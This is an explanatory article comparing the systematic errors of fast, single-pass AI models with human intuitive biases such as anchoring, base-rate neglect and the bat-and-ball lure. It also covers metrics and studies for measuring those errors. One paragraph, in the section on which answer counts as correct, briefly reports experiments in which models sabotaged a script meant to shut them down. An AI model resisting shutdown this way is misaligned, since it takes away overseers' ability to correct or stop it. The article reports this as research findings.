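# Systematic Errors of Fast Pattern-Based AI Models Compared with Human Intuitive Errors

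## Human intuitive errors and models that answer fast

Fast pattern-based AI models are neural networks that answer immediately, without first working through the problem. They are often right, but their mistakes tend to recur in predictable kinds of cases and often come with high confidence. Some closely match errors that psychologists have documented in human intuition since the early 1970s, and others are ones people seldom make. Software already relies on these models to filter spam, route support requests and flag fraud, where a predictable mistake repeats every time the same kind of case comes up.

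Most of the vocabulary for comparing the two comes from psychology, and a good deal of it from one article.

### Heuristics and biases

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics. A heuristic is a quick rule or habit of judgment that usually works but fails in predictable cases. In their first example, people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This is reasonable, because the more distant objects in any one scene do look less sharp. But the same habit makes objects seem too far away in haze and too close in very clear air. Each of these errors is a bias, which means that judgments consistently depart in one direction from a stated standard of correctness.

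The standard for judging distance is a tape measure, and Tversky and Kahneman used probability theory as the standard for judgments of chance. Psychologists use the term "normative answer" for the answer that the chosen standard requires.

Tversky and Kahneman described a man named Steve as shy, tidy, helpful and fond of detail. When people judge whether Steve is more likely a farmer or a librarian, they go by how closely he resembles their picture of a librarian, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman named representativeness. Resemblance is a real clue, but it doesn't account for the fact that farmers far outnumber librarians.

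To test whether people really ignore such numbers, the two researchers showed participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. For each sketch, participants gave the probability that it described an engineer. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, fixes how far apart the two sets of answers should be:

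odds of engineer = (engineers ÷ lawyers in the group) × (strength of the sketch as evidence)

Everyone reads the same sketch, so dividing the odds in the first condition by those in the second cancels the sketch's effect and leaves (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. The odds in the first condition should therefore be more than five times those in the second, but participants in the two conditions gave essentially the same probabilities.

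Participants did understand the proportions. With no sketch, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. But when they read a sketch of a man called Dick that contained nothing relevant to either profession, they put the probability at 0.5 in both conditions, ignoring the proportions, which were the only relevant information they had.

The article's second heuristic, availability, is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly judge that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter, because it is easier to search for words by their first letter. The third heuristic is adjustment from a starting value. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 in groups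 that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the true product is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few terms, run out of time and adjust the partial result upward by too little. This would make both estimates too low, and the ascending one lower because it starts with smaller numbers.

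Five biases recur in later work, including work on language models. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a starting number, even an irrelevant one. Framing is a change in people's choices when the same options are described in different words. The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Base-rate neglect is failing to account for how common something is, as with the engineers and lawyers. Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether an argument is logically valid by whether its conclusion is believable.

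Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes a famous experiment on framing. People choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain; the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people take the certain option. When other people are told instead that 400 will die under the first programme, most prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. Expertise gives little protection against framing. More people chose surgery when researchers described it by its 90 percent short-term survival instead of its 10 percent immediate mortality, and experienced physicians shifted as much as patients did.

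### Answering an easier question

The 1974 article did not define heuristics in general, and Kahneman later conceded that its descriptions of them had shifted between principles, processes and sources of cues. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) replaced the list of heuristics with a single mechanism, attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing.

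Kahneman gives the example of being asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people have any idea, but they can easily tell whether quick breakups come readily to mind, and they may answer that question instead. In Steve's case, people likewise substitute resemblance for probability. If this is right, they should rank occupations in the same order whether they are judging how likely Steve is to hold each one or how much he resembles a typical member. In the studies that Tversky and Kahneman cite, the two orders were identical.

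Substitution happens when the thing asked about does not come to mind easily, something related does, and the person does not notice the swap. Kahneman calls the ease with which a thought comes to mind accessibility, and it explains good intuition as well as bad. Practice changes what is accessible, so a chess master sees a position differently from a novice. Experienced fire captains under pressure rarely choose between plans, because usually only one comes to mind. The rejected alternatives do not come to mind either, so a person may feel no doubt about an intuition, whether or not it is sound.

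### The bat-and-ball problem

The best-known example is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents. It is a lure answer, meaning the specific wrong answer that a question makes tempting. Kahneman puts its pull down to two things: the total splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and ten cents is about the right size for the price of a ball. But if the ball costs 10 cents, a bat costing a dollar more costs 110 cents, and the pair comes to 120. The correct working is short. Let the ball cost *x* cents. The bat then costs *x* + 100, so:

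*x* + (*x* + 100) = 110

2*x* = 10

*x* = 5

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. According to the attribute substitution account, a person who answers 10 cents has solved a similar problem, in which the bat costs a dollar rather than a dollar more than the ball.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the bat-and-ball problem the first question of a three-item Cognitive Reflection Test. The second asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes (the intuitive answer is 100 minutes, the correct one 5). The third asks how long a patch of lily pads that doubles daily takes to cover half a lake if it covers the whole lake in 48 days (the intuitive answer is 24 days, the correct one 47). The questions require only school mathematics, yet the average score across 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates,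 was 1.24 out of 3. A third of respondents got every question wrong, and 17 percent got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring location, just under half had a perfect score. For the bat-and-ball problem alone, Kahneman reports figures from Frederick showing that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered wrongly.

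Frederick's case for a lure rests on three findings besides high error rates, which alone would only show that the problem is hard. The predicted wrong answers outnumbered all other wrong answers. Respondents who correctly answered 5 cents for the ball had often written 10 in the margin and crossed it out, but those who answered 10 had never crossed out a 5. Those who answered 10 also thought the problem was easier, estimating that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 estimated 62 percent.

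The neatest evidence is a control question in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The equation has the same form as in the bat-and-ball problem (2*x* + 13 = 37, so the bagel costs 12 cents), and the numbers are, if anything, more awkward. People still do much better on it, which is hard to explain by weak algebra. The total of 37 does not split obviously into 13 and a plausible price for a bagel, so respondents have to compute.

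### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists usually describe this with two labels that Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced in 2000. System 1 is fast, automatic, effortless and associative, and people have little control over it. System 2 is slower, works one step at a time, takes effort and can follow explicit rules. Frederick's example of System 1 is recognising your mathematics teacher at the classroom door, which happens instantly however clever or alert you are. His example of System 2 is finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. The answer doesn't come to mind unprompted, and finding it takes a method and the patience to use it.

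The bat and ball falls between the two, since it needs a calculation but also prompts an instant reply. On the standard account, System 1 produces "10 cents" and System 2, which also monitors what System 1 produces, lets it through with hardly a glance. Kahneman's explanation is that people are unused to thinking hard and tend to trust a plausible judgment that arrives quickly. The error therefore has two parts, a bad suggestion and a lax check. (Some psychologists dispute that the mind contains two distinct systems at all.)

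### What "fast" means for a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and computes an output from them through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies and combines the numbers it receives with other numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The weights normally stay fixed after training. A single computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

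For a given network, the amount of computation in one pass depends mainly on the length of the input and hardly at all on the difficulty of the question. The network does about the same amount of arithmetic for the banana problem and the bat problem if they are equally long. "Fast" here mainly means that a single pass uses a fixed amount of computation and cannot take longer on a hard question. The number of passes used to answer a question depends on the kind of model.

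**A language model answering directly.** Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each pass through the network gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and all the tokens before it. An answer of *T* tokens therefore takes *T* passes. A model answers fast when it uses very few passes and writes down no intermediate steps, as when a user asks for the ball's price and demands only a number.

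**Reasoning models** are language models trained to produce intermediate steps before the answer; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. They still work by forward passes, but they run many more of them, which takes more time and money. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Once it has written "2*x* = 10", the pass that produces the answer only has to halve ten. An ordinary language model can do something similar when a user asks it to work step by step, so the distinction between the two depends partly on how people use them.

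A **decision model** outputs a choice, a score or a probability and writes no text. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) demonstrates this with a small language model. In Tahir's example, getting an answer in a structured text format takes 11 passes, but blocking every token except the letters A to E gives a probability for each option in a single pass. Roitman traces the same single-pass pattern back to text classifiers of 2018.

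The excitement about models that answer fast dates from 14 September 2026, when the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, its first commercial model of this type. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that a developer gives Jev some text and one or more questions, which may ask for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a rating on a scale. Jev returns the probability that a statement is true, the probability of each option, or the case's position on the scale. It gives no explanation, so if it marks a message as spam, the developer cannot see which part of the message was responsible. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), reports in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models.

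Almeida also writes that Jev cannot hallucinate, or make things up. This is true in the narrow sense that Jev can only return answers from a list the developer fixed beforehand. As Tahir points out about such models generally, this does not make the answer correct. For example, a decision model offered "5 cents" and "10 cents" can put most of its probability on the wrong answer, 10 cents.

In Tahir's home-made version, the probabilities measure how likely each letter is to be the next token, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. TypeSafe says it trains Jev to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. The company has not made its training method public, but the calibration can be tested. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) sent Jev 10,000 queries to work out its design, and inferred that it reads probabilities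 directly from the internal state of a pretrained language model.

TypeSafe sells Jev as a "System One model", and Roitman uses a similar name for the whole class. "System 1" is an analogy when applied to any of these machines. Roitman says explicitly that the term sorts models by how they compute and does not claim that they reproduce human thought. People also disagree about how to sort them. Roitman puts all language models under System 2 because they generate text one token at a time, yet also cites deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal that deep learning, the technology behind those models, mainly does System 1 work. Both classifications are defensible, since the first is based on the number of passes and the second on what happens inside them. By the first test, a language model that replies "10 cents" in two or three tokens counts as slow, although it has written out no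 working.

The analogy between human intuition and fast models is weakest when it comes to checking answers. On the standard account, a person who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem has a System 2 that could have caught the mistake but did not. A model that answers in one pass has no separate process to review its answer unless someone adds one.

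## What makes an error systematic and how researchers measure it

A low score alone cannot show what kind of error a model is making, because different kinds of error can produce the same score. A model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may have done so by chance, and would give a different answer on a second try. It may subtract the smaller number from the larger whenever it is given two prices. Or it may go wrong only where people do, on questions whose numbers suggest a neat wrong answer.

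### Random, systematic and human-like errors

A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question, whereas random errors vary from one attempt to the next. Language models make random errors because the software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. A systematic error is human-like if people give the same wrong answer to the same questions.

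Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated random from systematic error by putting each question to a model at least 30 times. On multiple-choice questions, a tendency to settle on one particular wrong option counts as bias, and a tendency to scatter across the options counts as variance:

error = bias² + variance

One way researchers measure how systematic a model's errors are is to calculate the share of the error that is variance. A share of 0 means the model's mistakes are always the same, and a share of 1 means they have no consistent direction. In tests of reasoning models, the share rose with reasoning length and, in some settings, with model size.

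This measure is easy to misread because it is a ratio. If a model's total error falls from 40 units to 10 while its variance falls from 10 to 5, variance's share of the error doubles from 25 to 50 percent, even though the model has become more accurate and less erratic. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the raw data from the *Hot Mess* experiments and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

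A majority vote tends to cancel random errors but not systematic ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. The vote failed because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so these errors are clearly systematic. Determining whether they are also human-like would require human answers to the same legal questions. Some consistent errors are known only from models. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives the example of a "yes response bias".

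### Lures and controls

To find human-like errors, researchers have to record which wrong answer a model gives. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave OpenAI models 150 problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test and sorted the responses into correct, lure and "atypical" (everything else). Two old models had similarly low accuracy, with GPT-3-babbage getting 15 percent right and GPT-3-davinci-003 getting 5 percent. But davinci-003 gave the lure answer 80 percent of the time, while babbage gave it less than 5 percent of the time.

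One of these problems concerns a cave that fills with bats. The correct answer is 59 days and the lure is 30, but Babbage answered "about 10 days", which matches neither. Even its correct answers looked accidental, because nearly all of them came on problems like the one about machines and widgets, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the right answer.

The lure therefore has to be more common than the other wrong answers. On one reflection test in *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), 41.1 percent of human answers were lures and 22.8 percent were other errors. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher has to include other wrong answers for comparison. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, told participants that a park holds 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children, and asked for the number of children. The options were 20 (correct),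 40 (the lure), 60 and 10. A solver not drawn to the lure would choose it in about a third of its wrong answers, so only a larger share is evidence that the lure attracts the solver.

Even when a large share of answers match the lure, researchers need a control version of the problem, in which the lure is no longer tempting, to tell whether a solver errs as people do. A solver that always subtracts answers 10 cents for the ball, as people do. On Frederick's banana and bagel problem, it also subtracts 13 from 37 and answers 24 cents, but most people find the correct 12, which shows that the solver's human-looking error on the bat and ball problem comes from bad algebra.

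Researchers build controls in different ways, and not all controls rule out the same explanations for an error. Franiatte and colleagues deleted the words "more than", so that the park had 100 adults and the tempting answer, 40, became correct. Across this task and two others, their participants got about 90 percent of such controls right at first response, compared with 33 to 38 percent of the lure versions before any training. Their accuracy on the controls rules out guessing and inattention, but doesn't show that they could do the harder calculation, because someone who subtracts without thinking also gets the control right.

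*Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) used amounts that suggest no answer. In one problem, a cake and a piece of fruit cost $8.47 together, the cake costs $6.71, and the question is how much the fruit costs. About 100 participants averaged 2.44 correct out of 3 on problems of this type and 1.36 on problems with a lure (a tempting wrong answer), even though the arithmetic was more awkward without the lure. However, the cake problem needs only a subtraction, whereas Frederick's control is stricter because it keeps the equation and removes only the neat split.

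*CogBattery (2026)* shows why researchers need controls when they compare models' errors with people's. In its n-back task, the solver watches a sequence of letters and flags any letter that matches the one a set number of places earlier. Letters that match at the wrong distance act as lures. Models had a lure effect in the same direction as people's, but they also wrongly flagged many ordinary letters. Reporting only the lure effect would have made the models' errors look much more like people's than they were.

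The solver must also have the knowledge needed to avoid the error. Hagendorff and colleagues asked questions containing a false assumption, including one about the architect of the Sagrada Família that gave the wrong location for the church. "Antoni Gaudí" is a lure answer only if the model can identify Barcelona as the correct location. The researchers therefore reset the model after each lure answer and asked where the church was. If the model couldn't answer correctly, they reclassified its original answer as atypical.

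Questions that test for anchoring or framing have no single lure answer, so researchers compare answers to two versions of the same question. In *CogBias* (2026), a model estimates how common a disease is after reading an irrelevant high or low number, and the gap between the two estimates measures the bias.

### Safeguards against misleading results

Contamination is a serious problem because the classic puzzles and their solutions are all over the internet, so Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 50 new versions of each type of task, 200 in all. Psychologists have a similar problem with people. In Franiatte's study, 95 of the 147 participants had encountered the bat-and-ball problem before, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

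Changing a puzzle's names and numbers prevents a model from simply repeating a memorised answer, but the model can still apply a memorised method. When Hagendorff and colleagues gave davinci-003 two solved widget problems, its accuracy on other widget problems rose from 2 to 92 percent. A model whose training data included many such puzzles could likewise do well on a new one by applying a method learned from those examples.

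To tell whether a model prefers the lure or the first position, researchers reverse the answer options and check whether it still picks the lure or switches to the option that is now first. On a multiple-choice opinion question in *CogBias*, a model picked the first option 78 percent of the time, where chance would give 37 percent. If the lure always came first, a model like that would seem to share a human bias.

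An error that persists across several paraphrases of a problem is better evidence of how a model handles the problem itself than an error seen with only one wording. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tested whether models could work out how many sisters Alice's brother has from the number of brothers and sisters Alice has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is also his sister. Adding the sentence "Alice is female", which the word "she" had already made clear, raised the models' average success rate, so part of the apparent reasoning failure depended on the wording.

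Running each wording of a prompt several times shows how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. If the model answers each of two wordings only once and the answers differ, the cause may be the wording or the random sampling of tokens. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with a single sample per prompt mistake differences that come from sampling for effects of the prompt.

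Hagendorff and colleagues gave 455 people the same tasks they gave the models. Without such a group, researchers have to rely on published human results, often from experiments with a different procedure. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) acknowledges that existing human data were not a fair baseline because the procedures differed.

However, people can be careless, and careless errors are poor evidence of human bias. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on everyday problems about cause and effect, in which changing one word changes the right answer. Human accuracy was fairly low, but guessing is an unlikely explanation because guesses would not correlate with anyone else's answers. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem category and question format, the model gemma-4-12b correlated with individual participants as well as they did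 with one another. The paper also considers the newer concern that some participants used a chatbot to answer.

Matching average error rates can also mislead, because they don't show how errors are distributed across people. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated many different people taking a reflection test. It gave lures, the intuitive but wrong answers, 33.3 percent of the time, the same as the human rate after an adjustment for familiarity with the test. But half of the simulated people had perfect scores, so all the lures came from the other half.

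### Why 500 runs are not 500 questions

Repeated sampling easily produces a lot of data, but the runs shouldn't all be counted as new observations. Running the bat-and-ball problem 500 times mainly shows how often a model fails that one problem, and gives very little evidence of how often it would fail others like it.

The Alice puzzle shows that testing a model on a single set of numbers can be misleading, even with many trials. In one version, GPT-4o was right nearly every time with two sets of numbers and far less often with two others, although the reasoning required was identical. Running one of the easy sets 500 times would have suggested that the model could solve the puzzle, while running one of the hard sets would have suggested a serious weakness. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), a later version of the study, reports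 that reasoning models did better on the puzzle but that their performance still fluctuated strongly.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revives an argument that the psychologist Herbert Clark made about this problem in 1973. In it, two experimenters each test many people on their own choice of a few nouns and a few verbs. They reach opposite conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, both statistically significant, because each tested only a few words.

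A standard formula in survey statistics shows how much repeated answers are worth:

effective sample size = total answers ÷ (1 + (*r* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *r* is the number of runs per question, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 10 questions, 50 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers are equivalent to 500 ÷ 25.5, or about 20 independent ones. Getting well above that number requires more questions; more runs would hardly help, because with these 10 questions it can never exceed 20.

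Researchers can account for the repetition with clustered standard errors, which treat all the answers to one question as a group when estimating uncertainty. Miller described the method for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, using one that is three times too small is like counting every observation nine times.

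*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tests whether irrelevant details mislead models on a graduate economics exam. Its 45,402 scored responses come from only 60 tasks and 38 models, so the analysis properly clusters its standard errors by both task and model.

### An early test of seven models

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave 12 tasks to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. Most were classic tasks, several of them by Kahneman and Tversky. Each model did each task 10 times. The researchers judged whether each final answer was correct and whether the response was human-like. A wrong answer counted as human-like if it showed the bias that psychologists had documented for that task.

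By the published figures, human-like errors made up at most 37 percent of any model's wrong answers. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7 percent of its responses, but another 44 percent were wrong in some other way. Llama 2 7b, the smallest model, was wrong 77.5 percent of the time, but only 16.7 percent of its responses were human-like errors. The other wrong answers included bad arithmetic, faulty logic, and sometimes sound reasoning followed by a final answer that contradicted it. The models also changed their answers from one run to the next.

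GPT-4 had the highest share of human-like responses in the study, at 73.3 percent, mainly because this category also includes correct answers with sound reasoning, which made up 69.2 percent of its responses.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. In the Linda problem, people read a description of a politically active woman, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, and GPT-3.5 committed it in at least six of its ten answers. Overall, the models mostly failed in ways people don't, but this finding could change with a different set of tasks.

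The study is also limited by its use of the classic wordings, which the models may have seen in training. Several models named the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. The typical human answers came from the literature. Three tasks also had a version that people find easier, but the models generally did no better on these versions, except on one about the probability of having AIDS. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models were more familiar with the originals. Because the results describe models from 2023, the study is now more useful for its method of separating human-like errors from other errors than for its results.

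### Error consistency

Sorting answers by type requires a known lure for every question, which many tests lack. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure that requires only knowing whether each answer is right or wrong. They designed it to compare people with image-recognition networks, but it works for any two solvers that answer the same questions.

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. Some agreement will occur by chance, especially between two accurate solvers, who are both right most of the time. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency, written as kappa, is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

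kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 200 questions, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 125 | 35 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 125 + 25 = 150 questions, so observed agreement is 0.75. The rest follows from the accuracies:

expected agreement = (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62

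kappa = (0.75 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.34

With independent errors, both would have failed on 12 questions. They actually failed together on 25.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means the two solvers tend to fail on different questions. The maximum is 1, but only solvers of equal accuracy can reach it. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, agreement can't exceed 0.9, which caps kappa at about 0.74. If one solver gets everything right, kappa is 0 whatever the other does, because they share no errors. The measure is therefore of little use on tests where a model makes almost no errors.

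Kappa is also an estimate from a limited number of questions, and researchers long reported it without a margin of error. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) calculated confidence intervals in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* and found that many reported differences between image models were not statistically significant, though the general gap between people and machines remained.

Kappa's main weakness for studying human-like errors is that it counts shared failures even when the wrong answers differ. If a person says the ball costs 10 cents and a model says 15, both are wrong, and kappa counts this as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a corrected measure called CAPA, which counts two solvers as agreeing only if they choose the same option. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign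 to each option.

If the 200 questions above have four options each, two solvers who are both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, so expected agreement falls to 0.56 + 0.06 ÷ 3 = 0.58. CAPA is about 0.40 if the person and the model chose the same wrong option on all 25 shared failures, and about 0.11 if they never did. Ordinary kappa is 0.34 in both cases.

Even a high value does not prove that two solvers work alike, because similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two different sorting algorithms will put a list in the same order.

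### Which answer counts as correct

All these measures assume that the correct answer is settled. Nobody disputes the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but other tasks are less clear. A reader who sees "bank teller" listed next to "feminist bank teller" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, ranking "feminist bank teller" as more probable breaks no rule of probability.

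Researchers also choose how to score answers. In one of Franiatte's problems, participants read about a man who studied astronomy and likes science fiction, then chose the most probable description of him. The options included "a longshoreman", "a longshoreman and a stargazer" and "an Oscar winner". The researchers accepted "an Oscar winner" as correct because it avoids the conjunction fallacy, even though it is very unlikely to be true of anyone. A stricter rule would have produced lower accuracy from the same answers.

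Dentella and colleagues argue that a cognitive bias can be an error or a sensible adaptation to context, and they give framing as an example. A doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to that wording is using real information. Anyone who corrects such a bias in a model has to decide what the right response would have been. This argument is much stronger for framing than for the bat-and-ball problem, where 10 cents is wrong in any context.

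Ambiguous instructions can also make a model look as if it has a preference or a goal. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models working through a series of problems sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. The original instructions did not specify whether allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the work. When other researchers made clear in the prompt that it did, the resistance largely disappeared.

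Forced choices create a similar difficulty. Graham and colleagues describe a study that made models choose which of two countries' citizens to save. The models' choices looked like preferences between nations, but when a later study added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that each had one plausible reading and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. Models could reply in their own words and say if they found a question unclear. Sampled 20 times on each question, models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 different positions. Some of the inconsistency in earlier studies may therefore have come from the questions.

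## Classic human biases tested on language models

The language models of 2022 gave the tempting wrong answer on some classic bias tests more often than people do, and most of those errors have since disappeared from the best models. But the decline is uneven, and much of it depends on whether a model can write out its reasoning.

Binz and Schulz (2023) ran one of the first such tests in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, giving GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) problems taken straight from the psychology literature. The model committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem and gave the intuitive but wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because three questions are too few for statistical analysis and they were probably in GPT-3's training data.

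### Lure answers from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) avoided both problems by using 150 new questions in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, the preprint of the 2023 article described earlier. They tested models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 with random sampling turned off. Each human participant answered one bat-and-ball problem, one widget problem and one lily-pad problem.

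| Solver | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

As language models improved, they at first gave more lure answers, the intuitive but wrong answers that the test questions are designed to elicit. The smallest models gave evasive or garbled replies, and a model has to follow the question fairly well before it can give the lure answer. The largest GPT-3 models gave it 70 to 90 percent of the time, well above the human rate. The rate then dropped sharply with ChatGPT.

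The style of the answers also changed. Davinci-003 gave only a short answer such as "30 days", whereas 97 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and 85 percent of GPT-4's included some written reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore tested whether the written reasoning explained the improvement, by having the old model write out its reasoning and the new ones answer without it.

When the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" was added for davinci-003, the model wrote out its working every time, and its lure rate fell from 80 to 29 percent. But its accuracy rose only from 5 to 28 percent, because the algebra was usually bad. More than half of the lost lure answers became other kinds of errors, so the working made the model much less human-like but only somewhat more accurate.

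When asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, the ChatGPT models stopped writing out their working completely. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. GPT-4's fell from 95 to 88 percent, and its lure rate rose from 0 to 10 percent. Written working therefore helped GPT-4 a little, but even without it GPT-4 did far better than people.

Hagendorff and colleagues call this a well-developed intuition, and they showed how a model could acquire one. Davinci-003 learned to answer widget problems after two solved examples, lily-pad problems after seven (accuracy rose from 12 to 92 percent), and bat-and-ball problems after about 30 (from 0 to 78 percent). The ball always costs half of what remains after subtracting the price difference from the total, so a model can learn to produce the answer in one step. This kind of intuition may be narrow, because all 50 problems of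 a type share one template. Success on them is poor evidence that a model would correctly answer problems with a different kind of lure.

### Base rates

Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease. A test detects 90 percent of cases but gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

The tempting answer is 90 percent. But of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, while 990 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are real cases:

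probability of disease = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 8.33%

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used these figures in new scenarios and varied the base rate. The correct answer is 50 percent when the base rate is 10 percent, and 79.41 percent when it is 30 percent. A solver that ignores base rates would give the same answer to all three versions, so plotting the log-odds of its answers against the log-odds of the base rates would give a slope of 0. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1.

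The November 2026 study tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, and two older models with downloadable weights (gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3-8B). All had slopes of almost exactly 1, and their average errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.022 percentage points, mostly from rounding. People do better on such problems when the figures are given as counts ("90 out of 100") instead of percentages, but these models had no room to improve.

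These were not fast answers, however, because the instructions fixed only the last line of the response and models could calculate first. The results were very different in a follow-up that embedded the figures in a story and ran most of the models with reasoning switched off. Asked for a single estimate, Gemma 4 was off by 11 points on average, GPT-4o mini by 16, Nemotron 3.5 by 24 and Qwen3-8B by 26. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was off by less than a tenth of a point.

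Jhang used only eight stories and also varied the answer scale (some questions required a number from 0 to 13), which added difficulty. Still, Qwen3-8B had been almost perfect when the figures were laid out neatly. On the ordinary 0 to 100 scale, 14 of its 32 answers to the stories repeated one of the three percentages in the text. These include answers that repeated the base rate itself, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect, so the count doesn't measure that bias.

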